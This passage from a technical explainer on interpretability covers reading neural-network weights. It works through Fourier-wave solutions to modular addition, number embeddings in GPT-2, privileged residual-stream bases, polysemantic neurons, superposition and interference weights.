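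Tied embeddings limit the direct path further. If the model reuses its embedding table as the unembedding, then, ignoring normalisation, the direct path gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because a dot product doesn't depend on the order of its vectors. Real text is far from symmetric, so a tied model such as GPT-2 must use its layers to learn which word comes first. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) finds that under 0.2% of a model's parameters can be enough to make bigram predictions. These weights are concentrated in the first MLP layer, where the residual stream changes sharply from representing the current token to predicting the next one. Most of the bigram table in such a model therefore depends on a nonlinearity and can't be recovered by multiplying the two embedding matrices.

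## Reading a formula in networks trained on modular addition

For each weight in a language model's embedding table, we know the meaning of only one end, the token. In a network trained on modular addition, we know what both the inputs and the answers mean, and we know the rule that connects them. Researchers replaced most of the computation in one such network with a short formula, and the network performed slightly better than before.

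The task is to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 gives 1. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113. They trained a single-block transformer on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network had four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and a 128-entry embedding for each number. Its input was a, b and an equals sign, and it gave its scores for the 113 possible answers at the equals sign. It had separate embedding and unembedding tables and no layer normalisation. Weight decay was strong, set to 1 when a common default is 0.01.

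The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this late change from memorising examples to solving unseen ones.

### Finding the waves

For a list w(0), w(1), …, w(p − 1) with p odd, the sum of waves that a discrete Fourier transform gives is

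w(n) = m + Σₖ [Aₖ cos(2πkn/p) + Bₖ sin(2πkn/p)]

where m is the average of the list, k runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2, and

Aₖ = (2/p) Σₙ w(n) cos(2πkn/p)

Bₖ = (2/p) Σₙ w(n) sin(2πkn/p)

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave completes over the list. The transform turns a list of 113 numbers into one average and 56 pairs of coefficients, which is still 113 numbers, so it doesn't simplify the list by itself. For random numbers, no frequency stands out much. The transform is informative when the coefficients are large for a few frequencies and close to zero for the rest.

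Nanda and colleagues' analysis amounts to five steps:

1. Apply the transform to each of the 128 columns of the embedding table, running down the rows from 0 to 112.
2. For each frequency, combine the coefficients from all the columns into one overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares). A rotation of the residual stream doesn't change this size, so it doesn't matter that the columns have no meaning individually.
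3. Pick out the large frequencies. Only six were clearly above zero, and the rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
4. Multiply the unembedding by the MLP's output matrix to get the virtual weights from each neuron to each answer, and apply the transform along the answers. The same five frequencies appeared. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size.
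5. Write down an algorithm that uses these waves, replace parts of the network with its formulas, and measure the loss.

### Adding angles

At frequency k, the embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. Adding numbers mod p then becomes adding angles, because a full turn leads back to the start. Given the coordinates of two points, the network must compute the coordinates of the point at the sum of their angles.

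The formula for this comes from rotating the plane. A rotation by α moves the point (1, 0) to (cos α, sin α) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin α, cos α). The point at angle β is cos β times (1, 0) plus sin β times (0, 1), so the rotation moves it to

cos β · (cos α, sin α) + sin β · (−sin α, cos α)

Its new angle is α + β. Comparing coordinates gives

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

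Each term on the right multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Linear maps can't produce such products, so the network needs its attention layer and its ReLU neurons for this step. The last step is linear. The score for the answer c is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) = cos(2πk(a + b)/p) · cos(2πkc/p) + sin(2πk(a + b)/p) · sin(2πkc/p)

For each c, the factors cos(2πkc/p) and sin(2πkc/p) are fixed numbers, which the output weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

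With p = 5, a = 2, b = 4 and k = 1, each step around the circle is 72°. The number 2 is at 144°, with coordinates (−0.809, 0.588), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The two identities give (0.309, 0.951), which is the point at 72°, where 1 is. This is the correct answer, because (2 + 4) mod 5 = 1.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |

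With p = 113, a step at the lowest frequency is only about 3.2°, so the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.9985, about 0.0015 less than the correct answer. Every other single frequency gives an equally narrow lead, but over different wrong answers. At frequency 14, answers that are 8 apart differ by 14 × 8 = 112 steps, one short of a full turn, so the wrong answers with the closest scores are 8 places from the correct one. At frequency 35 they are 42 places away. Adding several frequencies therefore separates the correct answer from all the wrong ones. If the network's five frequencies counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.6.

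### Replacing parts of the network with the formula

Each of the ten waves in the output weights is multiplied by one weighted sum of the neurons' activations. According to the formula, each sum should be proportional to either cos(2πk(a + b)/113) or sin(2πk(a + b)/113). Nanda and colleagues found that these functions accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in the sums. Individual neurons were also fairly simple. For 433 of the 512, a polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency, with at most two multiplied together in each term, accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

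They then changed the network and measured the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their polynomials | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with a fitted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
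| Remove the ten weighted sums and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Without the ten sums, the network did worse than guessing, since giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73. Replacing the network's scores with the formula made it do better than the original, so the part of the scores that the formula leaves out was slightly hurting performance.

To study grokking, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did throughout training with only the five frequencies, and with everything except them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. The waves then grew in its weights until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

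Removing only one frequency at a time can make each one look unimportant. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which processes its input one token at a time, on the same task with p = 113. The network used six frequencies. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, because the other five still identified the answer. Removing one through six frequencies cumulatively gave accuracies of 100%, 100%, 87.3%, 28.3%, 6.2% and 0.9%, the last of which is chance.

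### A network whose weights are cosines

In the transformer, the waves appear only after a transform over many columns or a product of matrices. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a simpler network in which the stored weights are themselves the waves. It has no embedding table. There is one input for each possible value of a, one for each possible value of b, and one output for each answer. Each hidden neuron adds the weight for a to the weight for b and squares the result. In Gromov's solution, a neuron with frequency k has the weights

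from a: cos(2πka/p + α)

from b: cos(2πkb/p + β)

to c: cos(2πkc/p + α + β)

The phases α and β are random and differ between neurons. With p = 5, k = 1 and α = 0, the weights from a = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Anyone who knows a neuron's frequency and phases can predict each of its weights.

To see why these weights add correctly, call the three of them cos A, cos B and cos C. Squaring cos A + cos B produces the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Multiplying cos(A + B) by the output weight gives

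cos(A + B) · cos C = ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C)

The phases cancel in A + B − C, which leaves ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), half the score from the previous algorithm. The other terms still contain random phases, so they mostly cancel when there are many neurons. If all frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 are equally common, the remaining cosines add up to (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −½ for every wrong one, before multiplying by the common factor of ½.

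Trained networks came close to this solution. With both plain gradient descent and AdamW (Adam with weight decay), the weights became periodic and the output phase was usually close to α + β. Gromov's networks grokked even without weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorising).

Networks can also learn to multiply mod p, but Gromov could not find a formula for those weights. Multiplying non-zero numbers mod a prime is equivalent to adding their discrete logarithms, so the weights might form waves if the numbers were ordered by logarithm. A Fourier transform over the numbers in their usual order could miss those waves.

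### Why training finds waves

Other weights, without any waves, would also solve the task. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains the preference for waves by the margin, which is the smallest gap, across all pairs of inputs, between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so margins are compared between networks with the same total weight size. With a small penalty on weight size, the network that minimises the training objective has close to the largest possible margin, and it gets closer as the penalty shrinks.

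At each frequency, a neuron has three strengths, for its weights from a, from b and to the answers. If its phases are right, its average contribution to the margin is proportional to the product of the three strengths, summed over frequencies. The sum of the squared strengths is limited, say to 1. A neuron that uses one frequency can then have three strengths of 0.577, whose product is 0.192. If it uses two frequencies equally, each strength is 0.408 and the two products add up to only 0.136. Each neuron therefore contributes most to the margin when it uses a single frequency. Different neurons should still cover all the frequencies between them, because the margin is measured against the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the full set gives every wrong answer the same score.

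The proof covers networks with a single layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, trained on every pair, and it uses an unusual measure of weight size. In networks with ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on weight size, a neuron's strongest frequency typically held about 90% of the neuron's power. The transformer used only five of its 56 frequencies, so the theorem can't fully explain it.

These networks learned to use waves without being programmed to, but the researchers who read them had to recognise that waves were the right basis. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took considerable manual effort. Singular value decomposition doesn't require guessing a basis, but it would not always have found the same axes. In Rangamani's network, its components paired neatly into frequencies for the output matrix, but the first component of the embedding table mixed frequencies 47 and 29.

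Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the Fourier basis from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. If a is always 3, the answer is b shifted by 3, and every other value of a gives a different shift. Fourier waves are the patterns for which every shift changes only the phase. When the starting weights are small, these shifts determine the main part of each training update. Each frequency then grows independently of the others. Each of its three strengths grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, minus weight decay.

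As a result, the frequency that starts out strongest in a neuron outgrows the others. If we ignore weight decay and assume that all three strengths at a frequency equal x, then x grows at the rate x². If one frequency starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the second has reached only 0.018 by the time the first reaches 0.2. A single frequency comes to dominate each neuron, and weight decay eliminates neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough. The same equations move the output phase towards the sum of the input phases, as in Gromov's solution.

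Wang and colleagues also applied the method to networks trained on XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit. They predicted the frequencies in these networks and found them in experiments. The method could replace the guess, at least for tasks whose complete table of examples has a known symmetry.

### One circle, two algorithms

The right basis doesn't always determine the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers with p = 59. Both placed the numbers on circles in their embedding tables. The one with ordinary attention used the angle addition described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other, whose attention was fixed to weigh all tokens equally, used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

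The Pizza averages the two points instead of rotating one by the other. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. That takes absolute values, which ReLU neurons supply easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for the answer c is approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

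The first factor, which doesn't occur in the Clock, is small when the two points are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses the Pizza therefore needs several circles, so that pairs opposite on one are not opposite on another.

The two algorithms therefore predict different scores. Zhong and colleagues took the network with fixed attention and reduced its embeddings to a single circle. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The embedding tables of both networks contain circles, so someone who had read only those tables could easily have assumed that both networks used the Clock.

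Many networks did not learn circles. Among transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In both, each neuron follows a wave of one frequency. At frequency 14 with p = 113, numbers 8 apart are neighbours on the wave, so a neuron is active for a run of numbers spaced 8 apart, which they call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a few runs, and the correct answer is where the runs from different frequencies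 overlap. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

They also explain why so few frequencies are enough. The number required grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of scoring the correct answer above every other answer by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. The transformer uses five frequencies and the recurrent network uses six, which fits this estimate.

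The two accounts are compatible because McCracken and colleagues accept that the low-level computations differ. Their description covers more networks, but it doesn't include the Pizza's weakness on opposite pairs. Predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong still requires knowing which version it uses.

### A correct rule in a network that gives wrong answers

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) studied networks with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons trained on addition modulo 97. It found that most neurons' input weights were nearly square waves, not the cosines that many accounts of these networks describe. A square wave stays at one positive value for half of each cycle and at one negative value for the other half. Its strongest frequency holds only about 81% of its power, so a reader who recorded just that frequency would write down a cosine and miss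 the flat stretches.

The best shape for the input weights depends on the nonlinearity. Swaroop built networks of 64 neurons by hand, with cosines for the output weights. With ReLU neurons, square waves for the input weights gave 44% accuracy and cosines gave 37%. With squaring neurons, as in Gromov's network, cosines gave 96% and square waves gave 80%.

Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong. These networks got 0.40% of unseen pairs right, less than the 1% expected from guessing. Yet the neurons with the clearest waves still had output phases equal to the sum of their input phases. Swaroop read the strongest frequency and the three phases of every neuron, discarded everything else, and rebuilt the input weights as ideal square waves and the output weights as cosines. The rebuilt networks averaged 95.8% accuracy over 15 runs. Applying the same procedure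 to random weights confirmed that the procedure did not create the correct answers by itself.

The weights thus contained nearly everything needed for correct addition, but the original networks gave wrong answers. Rebuilding the networks gives every neuron's wave the same height and removes all irregularities, including whatever the networks had used to memorise wrong labels. Someone who read only the phases would have found a correct rule for addition and wrongly predicted that the networks followed it.

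### Number tokens in language models

Language models learn about numbers from text, where numbers don't wrap around at 113. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the Fourier transform to the embedding rows for the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Besides slow waves, they found strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where the period is the distance between peaks. A wave with period 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and waves with period 10 depend only on the last digit.

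They trained the model further on sums such as 15 + 93 until it answered 99.7% of them correctly. Then they removed either the slow or the fast waves from what the attention or MLP layers added to the residual stream.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. So the slow waves place the answer near 108, and the fast ones pick out 108 from its neighbours. The embedding rows were important for learning this. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when trained on the sums from scratch, but 100% when it started with frozen embeddings from the ordinary model and all its other weights random.

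However, finding waves in an embedding table is weak evidence that a model can use them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and set of word embeddings they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. To test for usable structure, they trained a linear classifier to predict a number's last digit from its embedding row, scoring it on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The classifier scored 85 on a transformer's rows but about 0 on those of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, although the LSTM's period-10 waves were stronger.

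A table with one column shows how this can happen. Suppose the entries for the numbers 0 to 7 are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Odd numbers average 1 more than even ones, which produces a wave with period 2. But the even numbers have entries 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the odd ones have 1, 2, 3 and 4, so no cut-off separates even from odd. The longer such a list is, the closer the best cut-off's accuracy gets to chance.

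Fu and colleagues then replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random in proportion to how common it was. The waves in the transformer's table stayed almost the same, but the classifier's score fell to chance. They conclude that one can't infer modular structure from the waves alone, and criticise both Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues for doing so. The criticism applies to the frequency plots in those works, but not to the experiments in which both groups removed the waves and measured how much worse the networks performed.

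Later work has found that larger models use similar waves. Fu and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) as further evidence of such addition mechanisms. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained linear probes to find the waves for sums in a Llama model's activations. Shifting the phases of those waves also changed the model's answers about cyclic concepts such as days of the week. The waves had base-10 periods, so the model seems to answer such questions with ordinary decimal addition instead of a seven-point circle.

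These experiments on language models changed activations. The only weights anyone read as waves in these models were the embedding table's rows for numbers. Zhou and colleagues describe what the 48 blocks after that table in GPT-2 XL contribute to a sum, but they don't give formulas for the weights inside those blocks.

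## What the readable cases share and what language models lack

Researchers can write formulas for an edge filter or for a network that adds modulo 113, but nobody has formulas for most of the weights inside a language model. Comparing the readable cases gives five questions to ask before trying to read a network:

1. Are the endpoints known? For each unit, write down what it represents and which data or test established that.
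2. Does the architecture or a symmetry of the data fix the basis? To check the architecture, rotate a layer's activations and apply the reverse rotation to the weights that read them. If the outputs stay the same, the stored axes are arbitrary.
3. Are there enough units for the features? Look at inputs from the whole range of a unit's activation, not only the strongest, and count the unrelated things that activate it.
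4. Is the path between the endpoints short and nearly linear? Change the earlier unit on many real inputs and compare the effect on the later one with the effect that the weight predicts.
5. Does one pattern repeat across many weights? Fit the pattern to some of the weights and see whether it predicts the rest.

The answers to the first four questions determine whether a single weight can be read as a fact about the computation. The fifth affects how much work the reading takes and how far to trust it. One weight that fits an interpretation is weak evidence for it, but an eight-parameter formula is unlikely to fit 49 weights by chance.

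| Condition | First-layer filters | Curve detectors | Token embeddings | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known endpoints | Pixels only; the filter itself defines the neuron | Only after separate tests | Tokens only | Inputs and answers; hidden neurons only after analysis |
| Fixed basis | Yes | Yes, through the ReLU | No | Yes, but usually as Fourier waves, not stored axes |
| Enough units | Mostly | Mostly, with gaps at some orientations | No, far more themes than columns | Yes, ten waves for 512 neurons |
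| Short, nearly linear path | Yes, one weighted sum | Partly; the multiplied weights skip a ReLU | Only on the direct path to the output | Partly; one attention layer and one ReLU layer |
| Repeated pattern | Yes, bands of light and dark | Yes, rotated copies | In some groups, such as months | Yes, waves |

No column meets all five conditions as stored. First-layer filters and Gromov's modular addition network come closest, falling short only because the hidden neurons have no meaning until someone has read their weights. In the digit classifier, the data define the units at both ends of every weight, but that network has no hidden neurons to explain.

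Weights can sometimes be read even when a condition fails. The embedding table has no fixed basis, but comparing whole rows doesn't require one. Deep language models are harder to read because they fail several conditions at once, so fixing one leaves the others unmet.

### Special axes in the residual stream

The architecture leaves the residual stream's axes arbitrary, but some axes still stand out in trained models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* examines a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took values above 6 or below −6, far outside the normal range. In an arbitrary basis, a large feature would spread over all the coordinates, so single coordinates should not stand out.

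A more general test uses kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate a list of numbers. If the numbers average zero, their kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers divided by the square of the average of their squares. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 499 coordinates of 1, 499 of −1, one of 10 and one of −10 has a kurtosis of about 15. A random rotation would spread the two large values over all 1,000 coordinates and bring the kurtosis close to 3.

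The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation lowered it to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis far above 3 indicates that the basis isn't arbitrary, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that it is, because the features' own values might follow a bell curve.

The researchers first suspected layer normalisation, which in its standard form treats each coordinate slightly differently, but the outliers remained after they replaced it with a version that works identically in any rotated basis. To check whether rounding errors were the cause, they rotated the finished model, which changed its loss by less than the usual difference between two training runs. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These performed as well as ordinary models, with a residual kurtosis of almost exactly 3. Transformers therefore don't need the special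 axes, which seem to be a side effect of training.

The main suspected cause was Adam, whose steps depend on the axes used to store the weights. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (4, 3). Plain gradient descent moves the weights along this gradient whichever axes are used, but Adam moves both weights by the same amount, along the line (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0), and Adam moves along it.

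A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, gives good evidence for this explanation, though from a small model. It reproduces the outliers in a language model with 12 million parameters and finds no privileged basis when stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam.

The special axes help little in reading weights, since they make up at most 5% of the coordinates in a typical layer. A better approach is to compare directions in the stream with vectors of known meaning. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares features in Gemma and Llama models with the models' embeddings, unembeddings and next-layer attention weights. It checks the resulting predictions by ablation (removing a component and measuring what changes).

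### Neurons with several meanings

The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers have a privileged basis, but this is not enough to make their weights readable if the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation to check whether these shared some subtle property. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the neuron detects several distinct features.

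Suppose such a neuron, with five meanings, connects to another with five. If we ignore the nonlinearities, the effect of feature i on feature j through this connection is

aᵢ · w · bⱼ

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i activates the earlier neuron, w is the weight, and bⱼ is how strongly the later neuron contributes to feature j. There are 25 such effects, and all of them contain the same w. If training increases w because one of the 25 is useful, the other 24 grow in proportion, and weights elsewhere must cancel any that do harm. The value of w alone can't show which effect made training increase it.

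Polysemantic neurons are more common in language models. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models, and that neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer distinguishes uses of the same token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) similarly describes early layers as combining tokens into common phrases. For example, many neurons together represent "social security", but each also responds to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly.

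Looking only at the strongest activations can hide the problem. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons with a large weight from one main feature and small weights from others. Suppose the main feature activates a neuron with strength 1 and occurs in 1% of inputs, while four secondary features activate it with strength 0.3 and each occur in 5%. Nearly all the top examples would show the main feature, although the neuron fires far more often for the others. Sampling from every level of activation, as researchers did for the curve detectors, would reveal the secondary features.

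The weights themselves can also hint at polysemanticity. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that the product of each neuron's bias and the overall size of its input weights differs strikingly between early and later layers. This fits the idea that a polysemantic neuron needs a strongly negative bias to suppress weak, unintended inputs.

### Why rare features share dimensions

Superposition may explain polysemantic neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d.

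Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that compresses n features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In the training data, a feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

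With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When all features were always active, it represented only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The simplest case, two equally important features in one dimension, can be worked out by hand. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The model can store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the second, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). If only one feature is active, the ReLU sets the other's negative value to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both are active, they partly cancel, which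 makes the expected error over all inputs p²/3.

| How often each feature is active | Error when storing one | Error when sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 5% | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing has the lower error once each feature is active less than about 57% of the time. At 1%, its error is about 99 times lower, because the two features are almost never active together. This advantage depends on the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions. In their experiments, networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another, like a phase change in physics.

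Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could do this for only 20 features.

| How often each feature is active | What the neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 100% or 30% | One feature each |
| 10% | Mostly one each; a few slightly polysemantic |
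| 3% | A small number highly polysemantic |
| 1% | More of them polysemantic |
| 0.1% | All highly polysemantic |

These results may explain much of the difference between the readable cases and language models. The modular addition network uses each of its waves for every sum and has many more neurons than waves. Edges and curves are rarer but still appear in most photographs. Language models, however, store facts about people whose names make up less than one in a million tokens. The same trend appears within InceptionV1, where later layers detect rarer things and have a higher proportion of polysemantic neurons.

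But Elhage and colleagues warn that much of the toy networks' behaviour may not carry over to real ones. Polysemanticity may also have causes other than a shortage of neurons, so having enough neurons doesn't guarantee that each will have one meaning. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work in which random starting weights, regularisation and noise happened to align several features with one neuron early in training, and further training then reinforced the overlap.

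The same survey cites a proof by Adler and Shavit that limits how far superposition can go. For a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs takes at least about √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. Ignoring constant factors, that is only a few thousand neurons for a million outputs. The minimum number of parameters, however, grows slightly faster than the number of outputs.

### Three features in two dimensions

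Even someone who knew every feature's direction would find confusing weights between the features. Take three equally important features in two dimensions. For sparse features, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose the network only has to copy each feature from input to output. The ideal weights between features are then the identity matrix, with 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. The weights the network actually applies are the entries of U = WᵀW, the dot products of the directions:

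| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

These nine numbers are virtual weights, since the network stores only the six coordinates in W. The −0.5 entries are interference weights. They connect different features, which the task does not require, and they exist only because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

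If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the sums are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU turns them into the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the sums are (0.5, 0.5, −1), so the network outputs each at half its strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the sums and the output are all zero. A reader who saw the −0.5 from feature 1 to feature 2 could correctly say that feature 1 suppresses feature 2, but the task doesn't require this suppression.

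Elhage and colleagues also define a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three add up to the two dimensions available. A value below 1 is a sign of superposition, but calculating it requires the features' directions, which in a real model nobody knows in advance.

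Interference is unavoidable in larger cases too. If n directions of length one share d dimensions, the average squared virtual weight between different features is at least

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

For the triangle this is 0.25, the square of 0.5. For 50,000 features in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions it is about 0.0013, so a typical interference weight would have a size of at least 0.036. Such a weight is small, but every feature would have 49,999 of them. If 50 other features were active with strength 1 and their effects had random signs, together they would typically shift a feature's reading by about 0.25.

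### Separating real weights from interference

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) report what they call preliminary results on how to tell real weights from interference. They give two main definitions of interference. The first is the observed weights minus the ideal ones. The second is based on removing one virtual weight at a time. A weight is real if the loss rises without it, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

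Both definitions identify the −0.5 entries in the triangle. Deleting the entry from feature 1 to feature 2 changes nothing when feature 1 is active alone, and it improves feature 2's reading when both are active. The definitions can disagree in other cases.

Their first network put 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. Only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights, those from a feature to itself, belong to the task, and the rest are interference. They trained the network twice with different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. Training twice is therefore one way to detect interference, if you can match the features in the two networks.

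In that network, the real weights were mostly larger than the interference. This is not always so. An earlier study of a one-layer language model had found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, whose plausible and implausible connections overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced such an overlap by giving their toy network a harder task, in which different features really do affect each other:

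y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here A is a random matrix made of eight separate blocks, with most entries zero, and v is a constant bias of −0.1. The network had to approximate this function while passing 128 features through 16 dimensions. Real and interference weights now overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The match with the language model was imperfect because Olah and colleagues could not find a version of this setup that kept all the desired behaviour when trained to completion.

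Removing each virtual weight in turn and measuring the loss would show which ones are real, but the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would require 100 trillion tests. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that take less computation, such as a weight's size, its average effect on its target, and how often it has any effect. These measures looked much more promising when judged by how much of the real weights' total benefit they retained than by how many individual real weights they found.

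Measures based on activity matter because the largest interference can occur between features that never appear together. Olah and colleagues trained another toy network on two sets of 100 features, never activating features from both sets at once. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. These weights have no effect on the training data because the features they connect are never active together.

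Whether one can safely ignore interference depends on the purpose. Interference is part of what the network computes, and an adversary can exploit it by activating many features that each interfere slightly with an important one. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. Olah and colleagues think interference probably matters much less for judging what a model has learned to do, but they are not fully convinced.

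The same problem occurs outside toy models: *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* finds harmful virtual weights in a trained transformer.

### Long paths and irregular patterns

Virtual weights describe only direct effects. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, so a signal in the residual stream can pass through or skip each of the 96 layers. That makes 2⁹⁶ possible routes, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Most may contribute almost nothing, but a single matrix product isn't enough to establish this.

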